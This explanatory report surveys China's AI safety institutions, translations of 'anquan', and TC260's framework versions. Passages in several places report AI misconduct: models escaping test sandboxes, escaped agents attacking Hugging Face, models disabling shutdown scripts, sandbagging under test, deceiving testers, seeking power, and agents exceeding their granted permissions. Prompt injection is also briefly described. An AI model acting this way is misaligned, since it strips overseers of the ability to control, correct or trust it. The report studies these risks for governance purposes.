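# AI safety institutions and research communities in China

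## Who works on AI safety in China, and the terms needed to follow it

AI safety is the effort to understand and prevent harm from artificial intelligence, whether through accidents, misuse by criminals or hostile states, or loss of human control over AI systems. In China, regulators and their technical committees, state-backed research laboratories, universities, and a few private nonprofits work on it. The companies that build the country's AI models also do some safety work, mostly because regulators require it.

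No single Chinese institution does the job of Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests the most advanced models and advises the government on them. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a "distributed network" instead. Foreign observers had spent about two years asking where China's AI safety institute was, and Paul Triolo, who wrote that part of the collection, now thinks this may have been the wrong question.

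### The terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the agents built on them. The models that qualify change quickly. Concordia AI (2024), in *The State of AI Safety in China*, gave GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 as examples, but neither is at the frontier now.

An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser or a command line. An agent can cause harm directly, for example by deleting files, whereas a chatbot's bad advice does harm only if somebody follows it.

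Alignment means making a model's behaviour and goals match what its developers and users intend. A model that gives pleasing but false answers, because pleasing answers scored well in training, is slightly misaligned. Researchers look for such faults with evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how safely it behaves. One test might measure whether a model can find and exploit a software flaw, and another whether it refuses when a stranger asks it to. Readers can learn little from a claim that a model "passed its safety evaluation" unless they know which of these the testers measured.

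Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot reliably stop or correct it. In May 2026, three Chinese agencies listed "operational loss of control" among the security risks of AI agents and told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. In one small warning from testing, researchers said that Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot, got around the sealed environment in which Britain's institute was testing it in August 2026 (Reuters in The Standard, 2026, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*).

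The last term is the open-weight model, whose weights (the numbers that training produces) anyone can download, run and modify. The training data may stay secret. Leading Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models, while OpenAI and Anthropic keep theirs closed. A company that runs a model on its own computers can cut off an abusive user or withdraw the model. Once it has published the weights, it can do neither for copies that others have downloaded, and a skilled user can retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests. Open weights can also help defenders. Hugging Face, the American platform that hosts AI models, used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to analyse a break-in by escaped OpenAI agents in July 2026, after more restricted American models had proved less useful.

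### Regulators and their committees

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) judges the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) to be the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. The CAC is also part of the Communist Party. Under a second name, it serves as the staff of the Party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission and ranks among the organs directly under the Party's Central Committee. The Party leadership therefore chooses its head, and public money funds it.

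TC260, the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity, works under the CAC's guidance and writes most Chinese standards on AI safety. Its best-known product is the AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding guide to risks and countermeasures. The state news agency Xinhua's notice of the third version, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), lists a CAC data and technology centre among the drafters, alongside research institutes and companies. Geopolitechs, in *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, read the earlier revisions as a way for the CAC to keep its influence without issuing new binding law. That reading is now slightly out of date, because by September 2026 China had begun to draft a mandatory national standard for the safety of agents.

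On 20 March 2026 TC260 set up an AI safety working group, and its leadership suggests which institutions have influence. *AI Safety in China*, Concordia AI's newsletter, names the chair as Zhou Bowen, director of the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. The four vice-chairs come from the national cyber emergency team, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank and testing body under the industry ministry. No university, company or private nonprofit holds a post at that level.

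The CAC shares this work with other government bodies. When the agent OpenClaw spread rapidly through China in early 2026, the industry ministry issued the first warning through its vulnerability database on 5 February. In mid-March the emergency team, which works under the CAC, warned of prompt injection, a trick in which hidden instructions on a web page make an agent leak its user's data. A week later the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual". TC260 followed with a draft guide covering the software from installation to removal. Bodies under three different authorities had responded within a couple of months, which is fast, but developers must work out whose advice comes first.

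### State-backed laboratories

The second group consists of research institutes that governments, often at city or provincial level, set up or support outside the ordinary university system. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) matter most for frontier safety. Institutes in this group rely mainly on public money, and the government that supplies it usually has the decisive say in who runs them, though it may well pick people from industry. For example, the provincial government founded Zhejiang Lab in 2017, and the lab's director since July 2023 has been Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba Cloud.

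Cities have their own reasons to fund AI laboratories. Graylin and colleagues report that superiors judge regional leaders on jobs, growth in business and tax revenue, innovation and social stability. A laboratory that trains large models and attracts start-ups helps with most of these goals. Safety research there develops alongside industrial policy, and researchers have to justify it in that setting.

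The Shanghai laboratory also shows the limits of this group's influence. It builds frontier models, receives government support, does commercial work and tests models, including some that compete with its own. Triolo found little public evidence that it has a legal right to see Alibaba, Tencent or DeepSeek models before release, or that its findings automatically affect a regulator's approval. It can download open-weight models, but only after they are released to the public.

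Graylin and colleagues also see a division of labour between the two cities, in which Shanghai builds the testing systems and institutes in Beijing work out which risks are worth testing for. There is some truth to this, but it is probably too simple, because the director of the Shanghai laboratory chairs the national working group that writes the standards. That position carries about as much influence over which risks are tested for as a scientist in China can have.

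### Universities

Most of the technical research began in universities. In its 2024 report, Concordia AI counted 11 key groups, most of them at universities such as Tsinghua, Peking, Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong. To qualify, a group needed a senior researcher with at least three papers on frontier safety in about a year. Output had risen from about 6 papers a month to nearly 15 over the six months before the report. These figures are now out of date, and they understated the field even then because they excluded safety research on smaller models.

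The state funds public universities, and companies join particular projects. For example, Tsinghua worked with the payments company Ant Group on a security framework for OpenClaw. China's Higher Education Law places the president of a public university under the leadership of the university's Party committee. The central Party leadership makes the senior appointments at the top institutions, including Tsinghua and Peking University.

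It is hard to judge from outside how much this affects a professor who studies, say, whether models seek power. Chinese groups do publish on that subject under their own names. In *How China Sees AI Safety*, the China Media Project (2025) argues that the Party's aims for AI as a source of national strength seriously constrain both scientists and companies. This probably limits what researchers can say about policy more than which technical problems they choose. Academics also draft model AI laws and debate them at length, but Geopolitechs doubts that much of this debate affects what the government does.

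### Private nonprofits

This is the smallest group. Its main example is Concordia AI, which has offices in Beijing and Singapore and is run by its founder, Brian Tse. Organisations like this have to raise their own money and cannot compel anyone, so they depend on partners. Concordia and the Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote a framework for managing frontier risks, and Concordia holds its own safety forum at the big Shanghai conference each summer.

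Concordia AI also supplies much of what English-speaking readers know about the field, through its newsletter and yearly reports. Readers can check most of the facts against Chinese originals, but Concordia AI chooses what to emphasise. It wants Chinese safety work to grow and foreigners to take that work seriously, which may influence what it calls a sign of progress.

The Party's reach extends to private organisations. Its constitution calls for a Party organisation in any company or social organisation with three or more full Party members. Control over information matters more in practice. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* describes how the company Z.ai published a list of software flaws that its model GLM-5.3 had found, then took the list down and announced that future findings would go through state databases. Rules from 2025 require companies to report serious cybersecurity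 incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. (US federal law doesn't comprehensively require public disclosure either.) Outsiders may therefore hear nothing about an incident that officials know in detail.

### The conference in Shanghai

Shanghai hosts the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) every July. *Xi Jinping calls for ‘openness’, opposes ‘one country’ rule in AI* (South China Morning Post, 2026) describes it as China's largest annual event for the AI industry. The ninth edition ran from 17 to 20 July 2026, with more than 150 forums and more than 1,100 exhibitors, according to a foreign ministry briefing that Zhitongcaijing (2026) carried.

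It is a trade fair with a political summit attached, and the summit now draws more senior leaders. Premier Li Qiang spoke at the opening in 2025, and President Xi Jinping gave the keynote for the first time in 2026. Xi called for measures to keep AI "always under human control", according to the English account by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026), *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony*. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies noted in DigiChina's *Forum* that the speech contained Xi's first known reference to loss of control as a risk of AI in particular.

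Organizations tend to save announcements for July, when ministers, foreign scientists and the press are all in one city for the conference. On the eve of the 2026 conference, 29 countries signed the agreement founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body. The CAC released an initiative on governing AI agents. Concordia AI published its yearly report on 14 July and a new version of its platform for monitoring model risks on 19 July, according to the newsletter's archive.

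The timing is a reason to read July documents with some care, because they are written for an audience. The 2025 conference produced a Global AI Governance Action Plan with detailed safety proposals, but *AI Safety in China* found it unclear in its *Special Edition* on the conference how the proposals would be carried out.

### Landmarks, 2019 to 2026

- May 2019: BAAI, with universities and companies, publishes the Beijing AI Principles, which already encourage research on the risks of superintelligence.
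- August 2023: China's interim rules on generative AI services take effect.
- November 2023: China signs the Bletchley Declaration at Britain's AI Safety Summit.
- 9 September 2024: TC260 releases the first AI Safety Governance Framework, as SESEC, a European standards project in China, records.
- February 2025: the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network that represents Chinese safety bodies abroad, appears at the Paris AI summit.
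- 15 September 2025: TC260 adopts version 2.0 of the framework, by the date in Digital Policy Alert.
- 20 March 2026: TC260 sets up its AI safety working group.
- 17 July 2026: Xi speaks at WAIC about keeping AI under human control.
- 14 September 2026: TC260 releases version 3.0 of the framework.

### How far Chinese models stand from the frontier

Beijing's interest in frontier risk depends partly on whether China has frontier models, and it nearly does. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many test results into one index of capability. By that index, every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States, and Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen. That estimate dates from around the start of 2026, and later ones agree fairly well. *China’s AI runs on American chips*, from 80,000 Hours, put the gap at six and a half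 months across dozens of tests in late 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, also for Epoch AI, looked at hacking skills alone and placed GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.

*China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026) put the difference in scores at around 3 percent in October, the lowest on record. This need not contradict Epoch AI, because a small difference in scores can still take half a year to close. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that the gap could be up to nine months as American export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) begin to take effect.

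Chinese AI developers are close behind American ones partly because they learn from American work, by distillation and by copying methods that others have already proved. ChinaTalk, in *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, estimates that they would otherwise be 13 to 14 months behind. Chinese officials can therefore treat what an American model does today as a rough preview of what a Chinese model, quite possibly one that anyone can download, will do in about half a year.

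Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group argues in DigiChina that this has led decision-makers to pay more attention to the safety of the underlying models. In her account, they treated it as a distant concern while Chinese models lagged well behind, and thought that regulating applications was enough. The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is consistent with this. It says that AI already shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating pace, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction outrun human foresight and control. The companies' priorities seem to have changed less. Alvin Wang Graylin's contacts told him in July 2026 that loss of control was still largely absent from the laboratories' priorities, and that developers already found the existing rules a burden.

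## One Chinese word for safety and security

Chinese uses one common word, anquan (安全), for both safety and security. Bit Wise explains in *China’s GenAI Content Security Standard*, an explainer on the ChinaTalk site, that in AI the word can refer to systems that behave as intended and cause no accidental harm, or to the protection of those systems from attack and misuse. Only the context shows which meaning a writer intends, and often it is both.

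The same two characters end the Chinese names for network security, data security and food safety. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) compares AI anquan with network and data anquan, and finds that its risks arise in more varied places and are harder to test for. Translators normally write "security" for networks and data but "safety" for AI, which introduces a distinction that Chinese readers do not see. They see AI anquan as a new branch of a single field of regulation.

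### How official English versions choose

Chinese bodies are inconsistent in translating the word as "safety" or "security". TC260 calls its guide the AI Safety Governance Framework, but the central government's English website announced the first version under Xinhua's headline, *China releases security governance framework concerning AI* (2024). TC260's own English text, *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), uses both words. It describes the technology's "safety risks" but translates the national slogan as equal emphasis on development and "security". It also calls for a "safe, reliable, equitable, and transparent" ecosystem, which Qiu's China Daily article, *Governance framework promotes AI security* (2024), changed to "secure, reliable, fair and transparent".

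The title of the national standard for generative AI services has also been translated both ways. The draft's official English title was "Basic Security Requirements", but Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated the final text as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*. Jeffrey Ding, who translates Chinese writing on AI in his newsletter ChinAI, avoids the choice by writing "safety/security".

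"Security" tends to appear in sentences about the state, and "safety" in sentences about the technology, especially in texts for foreigners. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, used both in one answer in September 2026. He promised to hold "the bottom line of security" and to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). But there are so many exceptions that counting how often "safety" appears in an official English text is not a good way to tell whether Beijing has come to share Western concerns.

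Western usage doesn't always separate safety from security either. The European Union's code of practice asks developers of general-purpose models to adopt a "Safety and Security Framework", and Chinese speakers could use one noun for both "safety" and "security" in that name. METR (2025), an American organisation that tests frontier models, quotes the phrase in its guide to such documents.

### The ideas that come with it

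The broadest of these is the "holistic view of national security" (总体国家安全观), which Xi Jinping set out in April 2014. It extends national security beyond military and intelligence matters to the economy, culture, technology, information and the environment. The National Security Law of 2015 wrote this view into law, with the people's security as the purpose and political security as the basis. Political security means, above all, keeping the Party in power and preserving the socialist system.

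Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, applied this view to AI in a 2026 article. He began with hostile forces using deepfakes and generated text to spread political rumours, which he called a direct threat to political and ideological security. He then listed cyberattacks, leaks of secrets, foreign technology monopolies, strain on the governance of society, and changes in warfare. HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密* reports these six risks, and loss of control is not among them. A standards engineer might not rank the risks as a security chief would.

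Officials weigh anquan against growth with the formula "give equal weight to development and security" (发展和安全并重). A guide to AI standards that CSET translated has a longer variant, "coordinate high-quality development and high-level security". The weights are not obviously equal, since version 3.0 of TC260's framework repeats the formula and, in the same sentence, makes AI innovation the "first task". TC260 wants regulators to leave room for trial and error, and also to act promptly against dangers to the public, the state or human survival. An official can therefore quote the formula when loosening or tightening a rule, which is probably much of its appeal.

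"Controllable" (可控) has two meanings that are easy to confuse. In July 2026, Xi called for measures "to forestall loss of control" (as translated in a passage quoted by MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, 2026), and he meant control by humans. The 2026 rules on AI agents also promote "indigenous controllability", which, according to the trade publication Forkast, means that agents should work with open-source chips and with Chinese operating systems and models. An agent that runs entirely on Chinese technology would be controllable in this second sense, which matters to planners worried about American sanctions, even if it ignored an order to stop.

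The meaning of "trustworthy" (可信) has broadened in a similar way. CAICT published a white paper on trustworthy AI in 2021, and version 3.0 of the framework has an appendix of principles for it. According to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, these include respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides. Those two principles concern how states treat each other rather than whether a user can rely on a model's answer.

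Content security is the idea that affects Chinese companies most. It means keeping forbidden material out of a model's training data and output. The standard is the "core socialist values", an official list of twelve values from prosperity to friendship. The Diplomat (2025) calls alignment with them a critical benchmark for whether a Chinese generative AI service counts as safe. UDN's *大陸修網路信息管理辦法 言論、帳號、AI全面納管* describes a July 2026 draft of new internet rules that would also require training data to conform to these values.

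Bit Wise found 31 risks in five groups in the draft standard for generative AI. The first group covers political content such as "undermining national unity and social stability", and the second covers discrimination. The library of blocked keywords that developers must keep and the test of whether a model refuses bad requests cover only these two groups. Much of the remaining list would be familiar abroad. CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* notes that biased algorithms, leaked personal data and copyright infringement are recognised internationally, whereas guidelines on answering questions about China's political system are specific to its censored internet.

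The same technical fault can raise both safety and security concerns. TC260 describes data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the data a model learns from or looks up, as a threat to accuracy and reliability. When the Ministry of State Security warned about the same attack in 2026, it put the risk of ideological infiltration by foreign enemies first, according to UDN's *陸國安部警惕「AI投毒」 實施意識形態滲透*.

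### Five risks compared

Several Western developers publish a frontier safety framework, which lists the capabilities that could cause severe harm and the precautions the company will take as its models approach them. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) introduced the third version of Google DeepMind's framework, which covers help with weapons and cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, and models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct or shut them down. The table shows which of five risks from TC260's version 3.0 belong in a framework of this kind.

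| Risk in Framework 3.0 | In a Western frontier framework? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination (a model invents facts) | No | It is a fault of reliability. Developers measure it, but report it elsewhere. |
| Unexpected autonomous behaviour | Yes | A model that deceives testers or resists shutdown could cause severe harm, and people might not be able to stop it. |
| Illegal information | Only in part | Instructions for a biological weapon count as dangerous misuse. Criticism of a government does not. |
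| Data leaks | Only in part | Theft of the model's weights counts, because a thief could remove the safeguards. Privacy law deals with users' personal data. |
| Supply cut-offs through foreign export controls | No | The harm comes from another government's trade policy, whatever the model does. |

The entry on autonomous behaviour would look familiar to AI safety researchers in London or San Francisco. TC260 cites industry reports of models that altered or disabled the script meant to shut them down, deliberately did worse once they detected that they were being tested, and broke out of a test environment into real outside systems.

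Hallucination and data leaks are absent from the Western documents because frontier frameworks cover catastrophic risks, while other documents cover the rest. The American standards agency NIST lists both in its 2024 profile of generative AI risks, where hallucination appears as "confabulation". TC260's framework is much more like that profile than like a company's frontier policy. The table therefore overstates the difference between the two countries if it is read as a comparison of all their concerns about AI.

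The remaining real differences are political content and export controls. TC260 puts supply cut-offs under a heading officially translated as "Inherent safety risks of AI", in the same chapter as hallucination. An English speaker is unlikely to look for American chip policy there, but the placement is less odd in Chinese because anquan also covers security of supply.

Chinese officials fear both that technology will escape human control and that it will escape the order of state and society. OhmyNews attributes the first fear to Americans and the second to China, but the same article finds that the Chinese list of risks includes all the American catastrophic risks and adds to them.

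### Protecting people or protecting the Party

Critics such as the China Media Project argue that the word is so broad that censorship can pass as safety work. In December 2024, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and other Chinese companies signed a pledge on AI safety, in which Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment saw a surprising consensus with Western developers. The China Media Project discusses the same pledge but focuses on the content standard then in preparation, which requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and monthly updates. One set of sample questions, produced partly by a body that helped draft the standard, treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power, and academic research or public art as possible forms of terrorism and extremism.

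Ten of the 17 companies behind the pledge had contributed to the standard. The China Media Project concludes that "safety" in the pledge probably means mainly the Party's political security. I don't think the overlap is enough to support that conclusion. It shows that the companies knew what the regulator wanted from their chatbots, but a company can obey a censorship rule and also mean what it says about dangerous capabilities.

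The models' behaviour is better evidence. The China Media Project asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. Models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none and praised the government's protection of ethnic cultures, while Alibaba's Qwen3 suggested some, along with government initiatives. The advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC 2026) got a similar result from Kimi K3, which changed the subject when asked to evaluate Xi Jinping but gave a detailed answer about Donald Trump.

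HRIC also reports on a July 2026 study by the Resilience Innovation Lab and the Strategic China Policy Group, which found that Chinese technical standards increasingly contain political requirements that make departing from a Party-approved account a "content security risk". But not all political caution in chatbots comes from such rules. When Meta's Oversight Board asked ten leading models, not all of them Chinese, to write political criticism, they turned down 34 percent of the requests about restrictive countries but only 14 percent of those about more permissive ones.

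The critics' most telling evidence may be a passage dropped from a draft national standard. In a February 2024 technical document, TC260 told developers to watch for long-term dangers, including models that deceive people, copy themselves or help to make biological and chemical weapons. Bit Wise found that the draft standard based on this document, released that May, dropped the passage but kept the political categories.

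Those who take Chinese safety work seriously can reply that technical tests don't depend on the content rules. For example, whether a model disables its own shutdown script has nothing to do with what it will say about Taiwan. Chinese researchers do separate the two. Yang, Cheng and colleagues' *M3-SafetyBench* tests Chinese-language models for "content safety" in one layer and "functional safety" in another. *AI Safety in China* reports that a state-affiliated think tank tested coding models for misuse in cyberattacks and found most of their safeguards insufficient. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found both concerns in version 2.0 of the framework. The Party's focus on content was as firm as before, and worry about loss of control and the abuse of open models had grown.

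This reply is right about the tests, and it answers the claim that anquan is merely a polite word for censorship, but it is less convincing about priorities. A company must satisfy the CAC on content before it can offer a chatbot to the Chinese public, whereas the framework's advice on loss of control is voluntary. The think tank that tested the coding models ranked loss of control of very advanced AI as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. Ding noticed that CAICT's safety benchmark included a model's "appeal for power" in April 2024 but reported only on hallucination a year later.

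The separation also fails for persuasion. Google DeepMind's framework and Chen Yixin's article both describe a model that can change millions of minds as a danger. A Chinese laboratory that measures this ability may be protecting the public from manipulation or helping the state keep out opinions it dislikes, and the same test result would serve either purpose.

Another reply is that Western governments have also moved from "safety" towards "security". Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In June the United States renamed its own institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The new American name drops "safety" without adopting "security", but the center's work focuses on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The renamings show that a government's interest in state security does not prove it is insincere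 about safety.

They don't make the systems equivalent, because the British government said at the time that its institute would not focus on freedom of speech. The American centre has come closer to political content. In September 2025 it scored DeepSeek's models on how often they repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives, but it published the scores as information for users. Caixin Global's *As AI risks rise, China and US search for different guardrails* (2026) describes a US federal approach that relies on voluntary cooperation over cybersecurity and avoids the mandatory filing and pre-release approval that China requires. An American company can therefore release a chatbot that scores poorly on political narratives, while a Chinese company can't release one that fails the CAC's tests.

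## How official standards define and grade AI risk

For most AI risks, Chinese regulators start with a technical document that describes the danger. Later they turn parts of it into standards, and some of those become compulsory. The process is fast, but most of the documents it produces are advisory.

### From guidance to binding rules

The CAC sets the direction. TC260 then calls together research institutes, universities and companies to write a framework, publishes it, and starts work on national standards for particular risks. Once a standard exists, regulators can check a company's product against it.

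OhmyNews counted 26 organisations behind version 3.0 of the framework. The first one listed in Xinhua's notice is the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, a research institute under the CAC. A year earlier, the national cyber emergency team organised the drafting of version 2.0, according to an official notice translated by Geopolitechs. Sheehan and Singer found that Alibaba and Huawei contributed to that version. Companies therefore help describe the risks on which regulators will later judge them. This probably keeps the text realistic, but it also gives companies a chance to soften it.

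The framework is not binding. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, calls it a benchmark that regulators may follow when they supervise AI products. The letters before a national standard's number show whether it is mandatory (GB), recommended (GB/T) or guidance only (GB/Z).

| Type of document | Example | Force on companies |
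|---|---|---|
| Framework | AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | None, but regulators may use it as a benchmark |
| Policy document | Opinions on AI agents, May 2026 | Little by itself; agencies must turn it into rules |
| Guidance standard (GB/Z) | Identity of AI agents, 2026 | None |
| Recommended standard (GB/T) | Safety requirements for generative AI services | Voluntary in law, but reviewers apply it when a service registers |
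| Mandatory standard (GB) | Labelling of AI-generated content | Companies must comply |
| Regulation | Interim rules on generative AI services, 2023 | Companies must comply |

China's Standardization Law limits mandatory standards to matters such as health, safety and national security. A company may not sell a product or service that does not meet them.

Sheehan and Singer compare the framework to NIST's voluntary risk guide, and expect China to turn its version into binding standards much faster. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0, TC260 released a draft plan of the standards needed to implement it. By October, some of the standards on labelling AI-generated content were already in force. But labelling helps the CAC control what circulates online, which has been its main concern since before chatbots, so the speed of those standards is a poor guide to how soon it will regulate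 loss of control.

### Registration before release

Registration is the most important step for a chatbot company. The 2023 interim rules apply to generative AI services for the Chinese public. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, the company must carry out a safety assessment and file its algorithm with the CAC. In practice, the regulator reviews the service before launch.

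The reviewers work from the standard for generative AI services. The standard grew out of TC260's technical document of February 2024, which shows roughly how the test works. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions at random from the company's question bank, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of a sample it should answer. The 5 percent limit stops a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses everything.

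The final standard adds detail on matters such as excluding personal data and unlicensed copyrighted works from training data. CSET doubts that regulators can enforce the stricter measures, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and replace their models often.

A bigger limit for frontier risk is that registration comes late. The interim rules exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a laboratory can train a powerful model, test it and use it in its own projects before registration applies. Some of the incidents that worry TC260 most, such as a model breaking out of its test environment, happen at that stage.

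On 22 September 2025, TC260 also issued emergency response guidelines for incidents that occur after release. They explain how to classify an incident, grade its severity and respond (Concordia AI, *AI Safety in China #23*). The guidelines are voluntary, but companies must report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, so a common scale should at least make it harder for them to call a serious incident minor.

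### Three versions in three years

TC260 released version 1.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024. A summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *China releases AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024), lists the risks it covers, including "information cocoons" (feeds that show people only what they already like), cognitive warfare and the misuse of technology with both civilian and military uses. The last entry, under ethics, is that AI might become uncontrollable. In *AI Safety in China #17*, Concordia AI judged the framework's treatment of frontier risks "substantial", which was new for a Chinese standards body.

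But version 1.0 did not rank risks. DLA Piper contrasts it with the European Union's AI Act, which sorts AI systems into four levels of risk and attaches different duties to each. A company could learn from version 1.0 what might go wrong with AI in general, but not how much care its own product needed.

Version 2.0, published in September 2025, was more practical. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, TC260 rewrote the whole safety guidelines section to follow a system from development to use. Geopolitechs counts more than 30 measures. During research, for example, developers should be able to return to an earlier version of a model. Before deployment, outside tools should be checked for vulnerabilities, and operators should keep logs.

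The second version also addressed catastrophic risks more fully. TC260 warned that terrorists could use AI to obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and told developers to exclude sensitive data in those fields from training. To address loss of control, it suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Sheehan and Singer report that Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, saw this attention to extreme risks as one of the most important changes.

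Wen says version 2.0 added derivative risks, meaning AI's indirect effects on employment and ethics. Geopolitechs says they were already in version 1.0. The two seem to disagree mostly about headings, since version 1.0 mentioned jobs and a future loss of control only briefly.

The main new development for version 3.0, released on 14 September 2026, was the AI agent. Wen says large models went from answering questions to carrying out tasks at the end of 2025. He describes the yearly releases as governance in "small, quick steps" in an interview excerpted by China Daily. The full Chinese text is in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026).

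### The risks in version 3.0

TC260 sorts AI risks into three classes. Inherent risks are weaknesses in AI models, algorithms, data, chips and supporting software. Application risks arise when people use AI badly, carelessly or maliciously. Derivative risks are AI's effects on social structure, the environment, culture and ethics, and the possibility that AI escapes human control.

TC260 classifies a model that seizes computer permissions as an inherent risk, an agent that launches its own cyberattack as an application risk, and escape from human control as a derivative risk. A Western AI safety researcher would probably describe all three as loss of control, so anyone who reads only the derivative class will underestimate how much of the framework covers loss of control.

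The entry on agents describes four ways for them to fail:

- **Identity and permissions.** Somebody steals or imitates the agent's credentials, or its owner gives it too much access.
- **Reasoning and planning.** The agent misunderstands the request, drifts away from it, or follows a goal that an attacker has substituted.
- **Tools.** An attacker tampers with a plug-in or with the data it returns.
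- **Memory.** The agent stores something false or secret, and the error or leak shows up in a later task.

TC260 has a separate entry for robots, which it calls embodied intelligence. A hallucination in a robot can injure somebody. The entry lists blinded or deceived sensors, faulty movements, emotional dependence on a carer robot, and failures that spread from one machine to the rest of a group. In warehouses and connected cars, a small fault in shared software could stop a whole fleet.

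One of the new passages covers autonomous cyberattack. TC260 describes an agent that is given a legitimate task but breaks the rules, forms an intention to attack by itself and carries the attack out. It says that in severe cases this could cause a large cybersecurity incident without any warning. Earlier frameworks focused mainly on criminals who use AI to attack. In this scenario no person intends an attack, so defences designed to detect hostile people would miss it.

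TC260 also treats deception of testers as a separate risk, and concludes that it calls the validity of safety evaluation into question. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* reports that China's framework recognises that advanced AI could obtain resources, replicate itself and seek power.

In the preface, TC260 calls for "attention and vigilance" toward AI that improves itself, but it does not assign anyone tasks. Elsewhere it promises work on common international principles for catastrophic risks, but that promise is not a rule either.

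### Five levels, three criteria

Version 3.0 sorts AI systems into five levels of risk based on where people use them, how intelligent they are, and how widely people use them. Safeguards should then match the level, ranging from none for harmless systems to strict ones for dangerous systems.

A model that helps a power company run a city's grid should be graded at a higher risk level than the same model used by a small firm to search old invoices. The model is equally capable in both cases, but the grid use is far more dangerous and affects many more people. TC260 leaves the details to each industry, since bank and health regulators will worry about different failures.

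Version 3.0 develops an existing grading scheme, although OhmyNews presents the five levels as an addition. Sheehan and Singer had already found a grading system with almost the same criteria in version 2.0, which they thought "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic". Ten days after version 2.0 was released, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on grading.

The scheme suits finished products better than frontier models. Two of its three criteria are where a model will be used and how many people will use it, and a developer that publishes a model's weights doesn't know either. Western companies' frontier frameworks mostly avoid this problem because they set their thresholds by what a model can do. But the Chinese scheme can flag a mediocre model used in a hospital, which a capability threshold would miss.

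TC260's criteria include how powerful an AI system is and where people use it. OhmyNews is therefore not quite right to suggest that American policy focuses on how powerful a system is, Korean policy on where people use it, and Chinese policy on what it does.

### An agent that exceeds its authority

*从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）* (2026), a legal analysis of China's agent policy published on Mondaq, gives the example of a shop's AI customer service agent that is supposed to look up orders. The shop's owner has also connected it to the payment system, and it starts issuing refunds. The example shows how the Chinese system handles a single risk.

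Version 3.0 of TC260's framework covers the refund case under identity and permissions, where poor access management lets an agent use tools or data that it shouldn't. It also covers a worse case, in which the model obtains access that nobody gave it. A shop can fix the first problem by disconnecting the payment system, but tighter settings may not stop a model that looks for ways around them.

The appendix on managing agents covers their full life cycle. According to OhmyNews, each agent should have its own identity and only the permissions its task needs, and a person must approve high-risk actions. When the owner retires an agent, the owner should cancel its credentials and end any processes still running. OhmyNews compares this to managing employees from hiring to departure. Like a former employee's password that nobody cancelled, a forgotten agent is a security risk, and it could be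 a worse one because it may still be running. A guidance standard on agent identity, GB/Z 185-2026, already existed when TC260 wrote the appendix.

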